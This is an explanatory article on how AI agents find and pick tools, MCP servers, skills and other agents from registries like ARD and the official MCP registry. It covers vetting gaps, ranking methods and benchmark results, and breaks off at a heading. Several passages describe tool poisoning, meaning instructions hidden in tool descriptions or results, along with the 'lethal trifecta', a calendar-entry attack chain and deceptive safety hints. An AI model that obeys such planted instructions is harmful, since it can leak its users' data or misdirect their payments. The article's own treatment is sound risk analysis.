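# How AI agents choose tools and other agents from registries and marketplaces at runtime, and the risks of relying on unvetted ones

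## Tools, agents, registries and what it means to choose at runtime

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions until a task is finished, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary automation by what determines the next step. An agent's model picks the steps as it goes, rather than following ones a programmer fixed in advance, as in a conventional workflow.

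A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that another program runs for it, such as looking up a price, sending a message or querying a database. For most of agents' short history, a developer chose those tools and connected them before the agent started work. Increasingly, agents look for what they need during a task by searching registries, which are searchable indexes of tools and other agents, and marketplaces, which are registries that also distribute or sell what they list. An agent that does this relies on code, instructions or services from strangers, and often no person has looked at them first.

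### How an agent calls a tool

The model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, measured in word fragments called tokens. The software around the model, usually called the client, puts the user's request and a definition of each available tool into this window. The most common format for these definitions comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the parameters the tool accepts and their types.

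The specification's example is a weather tool named `get_weather`. It has a one-line description about getting the current weather for a location, and it takes one parameter, a city name or zip code. When a user asks about New York, the model outputs a structured message containing the tool's name and the argument "New York". The client passes the message to the program that offers the tool, which runs the function and returns a few lines of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client adds this text to the context window, and the model reads it and continues. Tools return errors the same way. If a call to a travel tool includes a departure date in the past, the tool returns a message about the date, and the model can correct the call and try again.

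In this exchange, the model sees the tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but not the code behind the tool. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but it does not prescribe how each product should provide that control.

### What each kind of component hands over

Suppose an AI agent works as an office assistant for a small British importer. A supplier in Poland emails a PDF invoice for 4 250,00 zł, and the owner tells the assistant to pay it. The assistant can read the firm's mail and open files, but it can't extract the fields of a Polish invoice or send złoty abroad. It needs a component, which here means any tool, MCP server, skill or outside agent that comes from a third party. The four kinds differ in what the caller receives.

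A tool gives the assistant a function, such as taking a PDF and returning an amount, a due date and an account number. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes tools as having structured inputs and outputs and generally predictable behaviour, usually in a single request and response.

An MCP server is a running program that offers the agent tools, often several at once. It can run on the firm's own machine or on someone else's, and in the second case the invoice is sent outside the firm. Its list of tools may change over time. Tool names have to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The name a server reports for itself need not be unique either. The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July made connecting simpler. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, and a client can call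 a tool without first asking the server what it offers.

A skill gives the assistant instructions. Agent Skills, the open format that Anthropic first developed, defines a skill as a folder with one required file of instructions, which can also include scripts and reference material. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions and follows them, running scripts as needed. A skill for Polish invoices might explain which number is the tax identifier and which is the bank account. Installing a skill can be as simple as copying its folder into a directory that the agent watches, as *@skills* (2026) describes.

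An outside agent makes its own decisions. The usual protocol for working with one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that each agent publishes an agent card, a file stating what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A caller can fetch the card from a fixed path on the agent's web domain, get it from a registry, or have it configured by hand. It then submits a task and tracks its status, such as working, input required or completed. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, meaning that the caller cannot see its tools, model or plan. An invoice-paying agent will probably call MCP servers of its own, so the importer's assistant would depend on a second round of choices that it cannot inspect. Handing over a task together with some authority to act is called delegation, and it raises further problems about how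 much authority to give.

Products often blur these definitions. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic announced that MCP servers can publish skills alongside their tools. Claude models load these skills when needed, and the skills update along with the server. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* noted that the announcement did not explain how anyone reviews those instructions. A firm that thought it was connecting only to a set of functions may therefore also be taking instructions from the server's operator on how to use them. Other developers treat skills as a replacement for MCP. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found skills in nine and MCP in eight. One agent, Pi, supports skills but rejects MCP.

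Vendors also use these terms differently. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin is a bundle that can contain skills and MCP servers, and a marketplace is a catalogue of plugins, whereas OpenAI's Codex lists plugins and skills side by side, as *@skills* reports. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) identifies weak built-in governance as the main limit of MCP, and weak standardisation and validation across vendors as the main limit of skills. Someone deciding whether to rely on a stranger's component faces much the same problem with either format, because neither includes vetting.

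### From components wired in to components found

Under the older arrangement, a developer or administrator finds a component, judges whether it is useful and trustworthy, connects it and keeps the connection up to date. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, which describes a proposed common format for publishing and searching for such components, puts the limit of this method at dozens of tools for a keen developer, out of hundreds of thousands available.

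Counts of that supply depend heavily on what they include. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 MCP servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official MCP registry. It had install counts for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of measured installs. Most of the listed servers therefore have no visible record of use, and a developer who installed the popular ones by hand would cover much of the measured demand. The argument for searching at runtime is strongest for unusual needs, such as Polish invoices.

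The other pressure comes from the context window. In November 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that a typical set of five servers, with 58 tools between them, took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. At that rate, roughly 950 tokens per tool, ten thousand tools would need over nine million. Long lists also produce mistakes. Anthropic said the most common were choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect parameters, especially when tools had similar names.

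Anthropic addressed this by keeping most tool definitions out of the context window and giving the model a search function over them. In its internal tests, this raised accuracy on tasks with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and the smaller gain for the newer one suggests that better models cope better with long lists. But *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's current documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still reports that selection gets worse at 30 to 50 available tools. The search function can cover up to 10,000 withheld tools and returns five matches unless the model asks for a different number.

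In this kind of search, the model chooses at runtime, but only from a list that the developer supplied. Company registries widen the choice a little. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes one on Amazon's AgentCore platform in which agents find each other by capability instead of by a fixed address, and only agents that have passed evaluation for production use appear in the results. GitHub's agent finder, which Microsoft announced together with its specification, searches either GitHub's curated catalogue of public components or an organisation's private registry. The choice is widest in open registries and on the web at large, where anyone can publish and the agent may be the first on the user's side to look at an entry.

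Where an agent falls on this range matters more than whether it "searches". In a March post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observed that most clients trust a component because it is installed, assuming that somebody must have wanted it. That assumption is tolerable when a person installed the component, but when the agent installs components as part of its task, it ends up trusting whatever it has just picked.

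### The chain of steps

*CLI-Anything* (2026), a project that turns desktop software into commands an agent can run, describes how an agent discovers tools during a task. The agent asks for a capability, receives candidates, installs or locates one, loads its skill, checks that the underlying software is available and continues. This check establishes that the component will run, but the agent also needs a separate step to check whether it should run it. The order is then search, rank, check, connect, call and record. For the Polish invoice, the steps are as follows.

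1. Search. The assistant asks a registry for something that can read a Polish invoice and pay it in złoty. The best component may be missing from the index, or its publisher may have described it in words the query does not match.
2. Rank. The assistant, the registry or both put the candidates in order. A publisher may have written its description to win this contest, and so come out above a component that does the job better.
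3. Check. The assistant looks for evidence about the leading candidate, such as a verified publisher, a security scan or the result of a small test task. The evidence may be genuine and beside the point: a verified name does not show that the tool reads "4 250,00" as four thousand two hundred and fifty and not as 425,000.
4. Connect. The assistant installs the component or opens a connection, and grants it access. It may grant the whole mailbox and the whole bank account where one PDF and one payment would have been enough.
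5. Call. The assistant sends the invoice and gets text back. That text may contain a different account number from the one on the invoice, or instructions aimed at the assistant itself.
6. Record. The assistant notes how things went, for its own later use or for a shared rating. It may record a success because the component reported one, and so recommend to others a service that never paid the supplier.

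An early mistake can go undetected through every later step. If the search returns only bad candidates, careful ranking will pick the best of them. A false entry in the record then affects the next ranking.

### What the agent has to go on

Microsoft argues that to choose a component well, a client needs to know what it does, what inputs it accepts, what authority it requires, who operates it and whether it suits a given user or organisation. Under Microsoft's proposal, the component's developer publishes a file describing it, and search services index that file. Microsoft says that discovery does not replace decisions about trust, but most of the information an agent has when it chooses still comes from the publisher. The same is true of tool descriptions, skills and agent cards. Ghumare remarks that the examples in an agent card, which another agent may read when deciding where to send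 work, are closer to product copy than to documentation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads data or that its changes are destructive. While the protocol's designers were discussing these hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The MCP maintainers recount that they compromised by keeping the properties as hints and requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive. The rule is sensible, since a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, but it gives an agent the least help with a server it has never used, which is when the agent needs help most.

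Agents face the same problem as buyers in any market where sellers know more than they do, but the text agents read while comparing products can also direct them. Language models follow instructions that appear in content, and they cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones an attacker planted in a web page or an email. A component's description enters the same context window as the owner's request. Hiding instructions to the agent in a description or a result is called tool poisoning. A poisoned description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool.

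Even a truthful description would not establish that a component is safe, because the danger depends on what else the agent can access. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Researchers demonstrated an attack that chained a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The importer's assistant already meets two of Willison's conditions, since it reads the firm's mail and opens PDFs from strangers. A payment component that sends data to a remote server supplies the third. Its publisher could describe it honestly and still not warn of this, because the publisher does not know what else the assistant can access.

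## How registries collect entries and answer an agent's search

The importer's assistant still has to find a service that can pay its Polish invoice. Microsoft proposes the Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD) for such searches, which it announced with ten other companies in June 2026. ARD works much like web search, with registries crawling publishers' own sites for the files that describe components. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in draft v0.5, dated 28 May.

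### From a publisher's file to an index

Under v0.5, a publisher lists its components in a file called `ai-catalog.json`. Each entry needs an identifier, a display name, a type (such as MCP server, A2A agent or skill) and either the component's full definition or an address where a client can fetch it. Everything else is optional, even the description. An entry for a service that the importer could use might look like this, with the web address shortened:

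```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:ai:faktura.example:payments:invoice-pay",
  "displayName": "Polish Invoice Payments",
  "type": "application/mcp-server+json",
  "url": "…/mcp/invoice-pay.json",
  "description": "Reads Polish invoices and pays them in złoty.",
  "representativeQueries": [
    "read a PDF invoice from a Polish supplier",
    "pay a Polish bank account in złoty"
  ]
}
```

The identifier contains the publisher's domain, so two publishers cannot have the same identifier. An optional trust manifest lets others check that the entry comes from that domain.

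The sample queries at the end matter most for search. A registry converts them into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and compares these with the agent's request. Bu and colleagues recommend two to five queries per entry. In *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, Buytaert gives five for the search function of a personal website, including a request for posts about the future of Drupal. In *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*, the developer of 0xinsider, a site with data on the prediction market Polymarket, reports spending more time on the sample queries than on any other field and compares the work to writing search keywords.

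Nothing in this process tests whether the queries are truthful. Zuplo (2026), a company that sells API management software, advises publishers to leave the field out if they can't write truthful examples. But the ARD project's conformance tool, which checks only a file's format, warns about missing queries. A publisher who leaves the field out therefore gets a warning that a publisher who exaggerates avoids.

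A crawler can find the file by trying a fixed path on the publisher's domain, reading a line in the site's `robots.txt` (the file that gives crawlers their instructions), following a link in a page's HTML, or looking up a DNS record. The DNS record can also point to a registry's search service. Every ARD registry has to accept entries from crawled files, and it may also scan code repositories and package registries. With the publishing tool *ard-publish*, the publisher of an MCP server can submit only the server's address, and the registry connects to the server and indexes whatever it reports about itself. The tool's documentation presents the lack of an allowlist or application process as an advantage.

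Publishing a valid file does not guarantee a place in the index. 0xinsider published nine entries, but its firewall blocked the registries because it made exceptions only for crawlers it recognised. The developer fixed this and then, on 23 September 2026, queried a registry run by ora.ai, which returned none of the nine entries. A search for the site's name found it in entries that ora had written itself. A registry's operator can therefore describe a component in place of its publisher, and that description might be more objective or might be out of date.

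### The request and the ranked reply

An agent's search request has a text and, optionally, filters. The assistant might send this:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "read a Polish PDF invoice and pay it in złoty",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/mcp-server+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

An entry appears in the reply only if it is relevant to the search text and passes every filter. If a filter lists several values, the entry needs to match only one. Filters can cover any field in an entry, including fields that publishers add for supported languages or countries, so the importer could in principle require a service that covers Poland. But that filter would exclude services that cover Poland if their publishers left the field blank, and a registry may reject a filter on a field it doesn't support. Describing an unusual need in the search text will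 therefore usually miss fewer suitable services than filtering for it.

Under the specification, each registry chooses how to match entries to a request. Bu and colleagues suggest that a registry could use a language model to extract requirements from the text, or use embeddings to connect "foreign exchange" with "forex". The registry then returns matching entries in order, ten at a time by default, though the client can ask for up to 100. Each entry has a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the request.

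Bu and colleagues insist that client software must not interpret this score as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. A score of 95 next to a payment service looks like an endorsement, but a fraudulent service that copied the sample queries above could score as well as the real one. The current version, v0.91 of 26 August, probably keeps this rule. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) introduces v0.91 as a new way of expressing entries, mentions no change to scoring and still treats identity and trust separately from search. By v0.91 the file had become `ard.json` and identifiers began with `urn:air`, but older files remain valid.

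The `federation` setting determines whether and how a search extends beyond the first registry. With `none`, the registry searches only its own index. With `auto`, it also queries other registries, merges their results into one list and labels each entry with its source. Since v0.5 prescribes no scoring method, a 95 from one registry and an 88 from another may not be on the same scale. With `referrals`, the registry returns its own results and the addresses of other registries, and the agent decides which to query next. Each additional registry that gets the query also receives information about the importer's business, so the assistant should leave the supplier's name out of the query.

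Once the assistant picks an entry, it fetches the component's definition and connects using the component's own protocol, in this case MCP. The registry isn't involved in the call, so under v0.5 the exchange gives it no record of whether the supplier was paid. A registry could rank entries well by relevance for a long time while sending agents to a service that fails at its task.

### Who backs ARD and how far it has got

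The eleven companies behind the launch on 17 June were Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, Google, Hugging Face, Cisco, Databricks, GoDaddy, Nvidia, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon were not among them. The absence of Anthropic and OpenAI is more surprising than Amazon's, because both had contributed founding projects to the body that now looks after MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025) and both make assistants that would benefit from a common way to find tools.

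A registry may also offer its ARD search as an MCP tool, so a client that supports MCP could use it without built-in support for ARD. The project's website now has guides for connecting Claude and ChatGPT. The guides don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted ARD, and neither company has an author on v0.91 of the specification.

Some backers had working software on the day of the launch. GitHub released its agent finder on all plans of its Copilot assistant, according to *The Agentic Yellow Pages*. Hugging Face released a search tool. Google promised support in its own company registry within months, but it was not yet live when Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* covered the launch. In September Google added an ARD audit to version 13.5 of Lighthouse, its tool for checking websites, and the audit is due to appear in Chrome's developer tools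 as well, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*. The audit may do more than these earlier steps to persuade publishers to adopt ARD.

Search has developed more slowly than publishing. *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site*, an early adopter's account, describes a catalog that passed the official test and that a Hugging Face client read correctly when given the domain. But no public registry was crawling the open web at the time, so an agent could find the site only if it already knew where to look. In late September the developer of 0xinsider still considered publishing ready and search early. Version 0.91 is still labelled a proposal. ARD is therefore better evidence of how large companies expect agents to search than of how most agents search today.

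### Who controls the answer

Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement of ARD that "whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." It expects many such services, with different coverage and ranking methods, and considers the differences between their answers a benefit. An agent can also find components by other routes, and a different party controls the results in each.

| Where the agent looks | How a component gets in | Who decides what the agent sees |
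|---|---|---|
| Public ARD registry | The publisher posts a file and the registry crawls it | The registry's operator, through its index, cutoff and ranking |
| Official MCP registry | The publisher supplies an entry for one central list | The registry for the list, and any search service built on top for the order |
| A2A agent card at a fixed address | The agent's operator posts a card on its own domain | That operator, once the caller has chosen the domain |
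| Company registry | Someone tests or approves it | The company |
| Plain web search | The search engine indexes a page about it | The search engine |

The official MCP registry lets anyone download its full list, so other services can copy the entries and rank them however they like. AgentMarketIndex, for example, ranks them by installs. This limits the registry's power, but it also means that two agents that both "use the official registry" may see quite different results. API Evangelist, a site that profiles APIs, points out that an existing tool registry can become an ARD discovery service instead of competing with one.

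Finding an agent card involves no ranking. The card sits at a permanent, officially registered path on the company's domain, so a caller that knows the company knows where to find it. This would suit the importer if the supplier's bank offered a payment agent, but it doesn't help if the assistant has only a task and no company in mind. Cognizant's *The Agentic Web Needs Both a Phone Book and Builder Tools* (2026) describes a related project, NandaIndex, whose first version also starts from a known agent. It takes the agent's stable ID and points to wherever that agent is listed, whether in a company catalogue, a platform's registry or a DNS record.

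With plain web search, the assistant can reach almost anything, including components whose publishers have never heard of ARD, but it has to piece together each service's details from ordinary web pages. Microsoft also notes that a search engine has no standard way to combine its results with a company's private results.

Company registries give the buyer the most control. Google's Agent Registry, for instance, enforces rules on what a company's agents may connect to, and pins tools so that they can't change unnoticed. The system in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, which runs on Amazon's AgentCore platform, moves each agent from draft to approved to published. An agent must reach set scores to be approved, such as 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness. Publication also requires sustained results and a person's sign-off.

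The trial of that system was small, with six agents and simulated tool data, but it shows how much an "approved" label depends on the choice of test and the care taken in applying it. Agents running on Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but 0.22 in longer conversations, which kept them from publication. They would have met the helpfulness standard if the trial had tested only single questions. The trial also recorded one Nova Pro agent as passing its first check with a correctness score of 0.80, which was below the stated minimum.

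Referrals can also bypass a company's curation. In the specification's example, a user asks for a flight to Tokyo and an expense report. The company's registry returns an approved internal agent for the expenses and refers the assistant to a public registry, where it finds an agent to book the flight. The company may never have reviewed that booking agent. Because the client chooses the `federation` setting, a company that wants only approved components has to restrict which outside services its agents can reach, as well as curate its registry.

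### What the official MCP registry contains

The official MCP registry is open, so researchers can measure what is in it. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, collected every entry on 14 July 2026 and again on 22 August. In those 39 days, the number of servers grew from 16,548 to 24,135, about 195 a day. If AgentMarketIndex's December figure counts servers in the same way, the registry more than tripled in the following fifteen weeks.

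The share of servers available only as hosted services, whose code nobody at the importer's firm can examine, rose from 43% to 50%. The share available only as packages to install fell from 50% to 44%.

Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a list of 7,258 active ones. All of them run on the user's own machine and come as packages from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. Earlier studies mostly looked at popular servers or ones that researchers had managed to get running. Afsar's software launched each of the 400 servers once, without passwords or keys, and attempted the handshake, an opening exchange in which client and server agree on a protocol version.

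Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake, 150 (37.5%) never started, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials and two had unavailable packages. Failure to start was almost three times as common as the need for credentials, which is the reason researchers usually give when they can't test a public server.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. Every tool had a valid schema, but 58.8% had none of MCP's safety hints. Publishers appear to decide whether to add hints for a whole server at once, since 72 servers labelled all their tools and 122 labelled none. MCP's rule for missing hints would require a client to treat all the unlabelled tools as potentially destructive, even those that only look something up.

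Afsar had run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of reference examples and popular community projects. Sixteen of them (66.7%) completed the handshake, and 41.5% of their tools lacked hints, so the hand-picked sample made the registry look better on both measures. A difference in this direction is plausible because people maintain popular servers and write reference servers to be exemplary. Its size is much less certain, because if four fewer servers had completed the handshake, the rate would have been 50%, almost the same as in the random sample.

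The random sample also covers only one type of package run in one way, a category that made up 30.7% of the registry in August, down from 35.1% in July. It contains no servers available only as hosted services, the fastest-growing group. Each server got only one attempt, so a temporary fault counted as a failure, and the true share that can start is probably somewhat above 48.8%.

Other research that Afsar cites suggests that dead entries also occur outside this sample. The MCPZoo project used AI agents to repair servers that wouldn't run, but could still test only 37,288 of 64,611 (58%). Padilla's audit of servers on the open internet found that 41.6% disappeared within three days.

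Search results may also offer less choice than they seem to. Afsar found no near-identical tool descriptions from different publishers, but Kim and colleagues found a lot of copied code in the 7,508 MCP code repositories they studied. Afsar could not rule out that some publishers copy a program and rewrite its description. If so, an assistant that rejects one payment tool and tries the next result could get the same code under another name.

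Based on these findings, if a server's relevance is unrelated to whether it starts, an agent that takes the top three npm packages has about an 87% chance that at least one starts, but only a 12% chance that all three do. Trying candidates until one responds is therefore effective. But to learn whether a package starts, the agent has to download and run it, as Afsar's software did. An assistant that works down the list this way will run code from several unknown publishers on the firm's machine, including some whose tools it never uses.

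## Matching a task to written descriptions

ARD leaves the method of matching a request to entries up to each registry. Search systems usually do this in two steps. Retrieval quickly cuts thousands of entries down to a short list, and reranking then puts that list in a better order. Both steps use only the text of the entries and don't run the components.

### Ways to compare texts

BM25, a formula from the 1990s for scoring keyword matches, is still common, and Anthropic offers it as one of two built-in ways for its models to search for tools. For each word in the request that also appears in a tool's description, BM25 adds this amount to the tool's score:

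```
IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))
```

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the description, and k and b are constants, typically about 1.2 and 0.75. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. In an index of 10,000 tools, "złoty" would have a weight of about 7.5 if five descriptions contained it, "invoice" about 4.6 if 100 did, and "data" about 0.9 if 4,000 did. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so in a description of average length, ten mentions score only about twice as much as one. Long descriptions lose some points because they are more likely to contain any given word by chance.

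BM25 fails when the publisher and the agent use different words. If the importer's assistant searches for "settle a supplier's bill", a tool that "pays invoices" scores zero. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that ARD registries can use, get around this. The registry computes an embedding for every description in advance, computes one for the request when it arrives, and compares them by cosine similarity:

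```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists leaves only their direction, so a value of 1 means they point the same way and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. "Bill" and "invoice" would have a high value. Unfortunately, so would "creates Polish invoices" and "pays Polish invoices", which are about the same subject but describe different jobs.

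Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested embedding search on 121 tools from five MCP servers, using 140 requests and an embedding model from 2022. When the search returned three tools, it found 87% of the relevant ones for requests about time and weather, but only 49% for requests about files. File tools are harder to tell apart because the descriptions for reading, writing, copying and moving a file are similar. The file server also had more tools (23 against 10), which probably explains part of the gap.

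A hybrid search uses both keywords and embeddings. Their scores aren't on the same scale, so one common approach combines ranks instead. It gives each tool 1/(60 + rank) for each list and adds the two values. A tool ranked third in both lists gets 0.0317, narrowly beating one ranked first by keywords and ninth by embeddings, which gets 0.0309.

For reranking, a model reads the request and one description together and scores how well they fit. It can detect that the importer wants to pay an invoice but the tool only creates invoices. An embedding can't make this comparison directly because it summarises the description before anyone has made a request. But reranking requires running the model once for every candidate, which is practical for 50 tools and slow for 10,000.

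Two-stage routing narrows the search by choosing a server first and then a tool on it. Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, trained small models to do this. The model sees a compact index of servers, picks one, sees the names of its tools and loads full definitions only for those it needs. OpenAI's *Tool search*, a guide to its current API, describes a similar arrangement, in which the model at first sees only each server's name and description. The model has much less text to read this way, but a tool is hard to find if its server's description gives no hint of it. For example, a server described as "accounting for small firms" might well have a tool for paying Polish invoices, but the model would have to guess that.

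### Measuring a short list

Suppose the importer's assistant gets these five candidates. A tool scores 2 for usefulness if it does the whole job, 1 if it does part of it and 0 if it doesn't help.

| Rank | What the tool does | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates Polish invoices | 0 |
| 2 | Reads Polish invoices and pays them | 2 |
| 3 | Reads PDF invoices | 1 |
| 4 | Gives exchange rates for the złoty | 0 |
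| 5 | Makes bank transfers in złoty | 1 |

The index contains another bank transfer tool, with a usefulness of 1, which the search missed because its description is in Polish. Four tools in the index are therefore useful.

Recall at k is the share of useful tools that appear in the first k results:

```
Recall@k = useful tools in the first k results / all useful tools in the index

Recall@3 = 2/4 = 0.50
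Recall@5 = 3/4 = 0.75
```

Recall ignores the order of the results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes account of it by giving less credit for useful tools further down, and then comparing the total with that of the best possible list:

```
DCG@k  = sum of usefulness / log₂(rank + 1) over the first k results
NDCG@k = DCG@k / DCG@k of the best possible list

DCG@5           = 0 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 + 0 + 1/2.585 = 2.15
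Best possible   = 2/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 + 1/2.322 + 0 = 3.56
NDCG@5          = 2.15 / 3.56 = 0.60
```

If a reranker swapped the top two candidates, NDCG would rise to 0.81 and recall at 5 would stay at 0.75. Recall matters more when the model reads the whole list before choosing, and NDCG matters more when the model tends to take the first tool. If the useful tool isn't on the list, reranking can improve either measure only by pulling that tool up from just below the cutoff.

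In the test by Mudunuri and colleagues, average recall was 59.6% with three tools retrieved, 72.5% with five and 90.6% with ten. They put more emphasis on the hit rate, the share of requests for which at least one relevant tool appeared, which was 97.1% with three. The hit rate is the right measure if any one of the relevant tools would do, but it overstates how well the search worked if the task needs several. For example, a search that finds a tool for reading an invoice but none for paying it still counts as a hit. Some of the numbers also look wrong. With a single tool retrieved, the hit rate has to equal precision (the share of retrieved tools that are relevant), but the paper gives 85.0% for one and 92.1% for the other.

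Retrieval limits how often an assistant can complete its tasks. Suppose the search finds the right tool 80% of the time, the model then chooses it 90% of the time, and it uses the chosen tool correctly 85% of the time. The assistant succeeds in about 61% of its tasks (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85). A model that chose and used tools perfectly would raise this only to 80%. The limit is lower for tasks that need several tools. If the search has an independent 80% chance of finding each of three tools, it finds all three only about 51% of the time.

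### When the agent has to find its own tools

ToolBench (2024) was an early attempt to test agents on a very large set of tools, covering more than 16,000 web APIs. According to *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), ToolBench's creators reported that a large fraction of their machine-written requests and solutions were flawed. In ToolRet (2025), which tested the retrieval step separately, search models that did well on ordinary documents did poorly at finding tools.

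Kamiński and colleagues had AI agents pursue realistic goals on 121 live MCP servers and turned the successful runs into tasks. A model passes if its calls produce the required effects, such as retrieving a year of share prices, and it may use any equivalent tool that the original run covered. In the main test, each model gets a controlled pool containing every tool it needs plus some it doesn't. Even with this help, the best of 24 models solved only 51% of the 750 tasks in all three attempts.

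For 150 of those tasks, the researchers removed that help and had four models find their tools among all 1,168 in the catalogue. They tried three approaches: showing the model the tools whose embeddings were nearest to the task's, routing it first to a server and then to a tool, and showing it the whole catalogue. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed on a single attempt and, in the last column, the percentage for which it had access to every tool it needed.

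| Tools shown to the model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen | All needed tools available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pool | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 100 |
| 4 nearest | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| 8 nearest | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
| 16 nearest | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 | 62.7 |
| 32 nearest | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 75.3 |
| Server first, then tools | 28.0 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.0 | – |
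| All 1,168 | – | – | 36.0 | – | 100 |

Each pass rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. The drop from the controlled pool to the eight nearest tools is much larger, at 16 to 23 points. In an earlier draw of 150 tasks, one model's pass rate dropped 20.6 points, close to its 23.3-point drop this time.

Most of the loss came from missing tools. When the search missed a necessary tool, only one of 1,905 attempts passed. The researchers also repeated the test with eight tools, counting a task as solved only if the model passed all three attempts. The models then solved 40% to 53% of the tasks for which they had every necessary tool, and none of the others. For Qwen, the illustrative product above becomes 0.48 × 0.53, or about 25% of all tasks.

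The better models lost more, so Qwen's lead over Haiku shrank from 16.7 points in the controlled pool to 9.3 with the eight nearest tools and 6.0 with the four nearest. A firm that pays for a stronger model therefore gets less for its money if the search that selects the tools is poor. None of these four models is among the strongest of December 2026, but a stronger one would have the same limit, because no model can call a tool it has not been given.

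Routing by server did better than showing the eight nearest tools for all four models, and about as well as showing the 16 nearest. Showing every tool did surprisingly well for MiniMax, the only model tested this way. It passed 36.0%, eight points below its result in the controlled pool, compared with a 20-point drop when it was shown only the eight nearest tools. Missing the right tools therefore lowered its score more than twice as much as having too many. But showing all 1,168 definitions is expensive because it made each prompt 10 to 30 times as long as in any other condition.

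The test probably understates how well retrieval can work, because it searched only once, using the text of the whole task. That single query had to find every tool for every step. An agent that searched first for an invoice reader and later for a way to send złoty would probably find more of the tools it needed.

### Similar tools on the short list

Even when the list includes the right tool, it also includes similar ones. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with this difficulty, made up of 1,000 tasks written by human experts. Each task comes with 6 to 37 tools. On average, about four are necessary and eleven are distractors, which are irrelevant tools chosen from similar categories. The requests don't name any tool or server. For example, a task about research papers and an advertising campaign requires one search function for the papers and two functions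 from the note-taking service Notion. The model is also given three unnecessary Notion functions.

Across 20 models, Bandi and colleagues attributed 9.0% of failures mainly to choosing the wrong tool, or roughly 3% of all attempts. Wrong tool choice was the main cause of 1.7% of failures for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.0% for GPT-5.5, two of the newest models in the study. Nearly two thirds of failures were unrelated to tool calls, typically because the model stopped too early, misunderstood the task or combined its findings incorrectly. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

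These results show that models cope with distractors fairly well, but Bandi and colleagues did not run the same tasks without distractors, so we can't tell how much they hurt performance. Kamiński and colleagues came closer to measuring this by changing the type of distractor. They gave five models 350 tasks each and varied the share of distractors that were alternatives to the right tool from none to all. These alternatives included tools with the same name on other servers. Accuracy hardly changed. Before a second test, on two models, they predicted that deliberately confusing distractors would raise the rate of calls to the right tool on the wrong server by at least 15 points, but the rate rose by 0.6 points.

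For the importer, this suggests that the assistant is unlikely to choose an honestly described tool for creating invoices over an honestly described one for paying them, provided both are on the list. We can infer little from it about tools whose publishers wrote the descriptions to lure agents away from a competitor.

### What the labs offer

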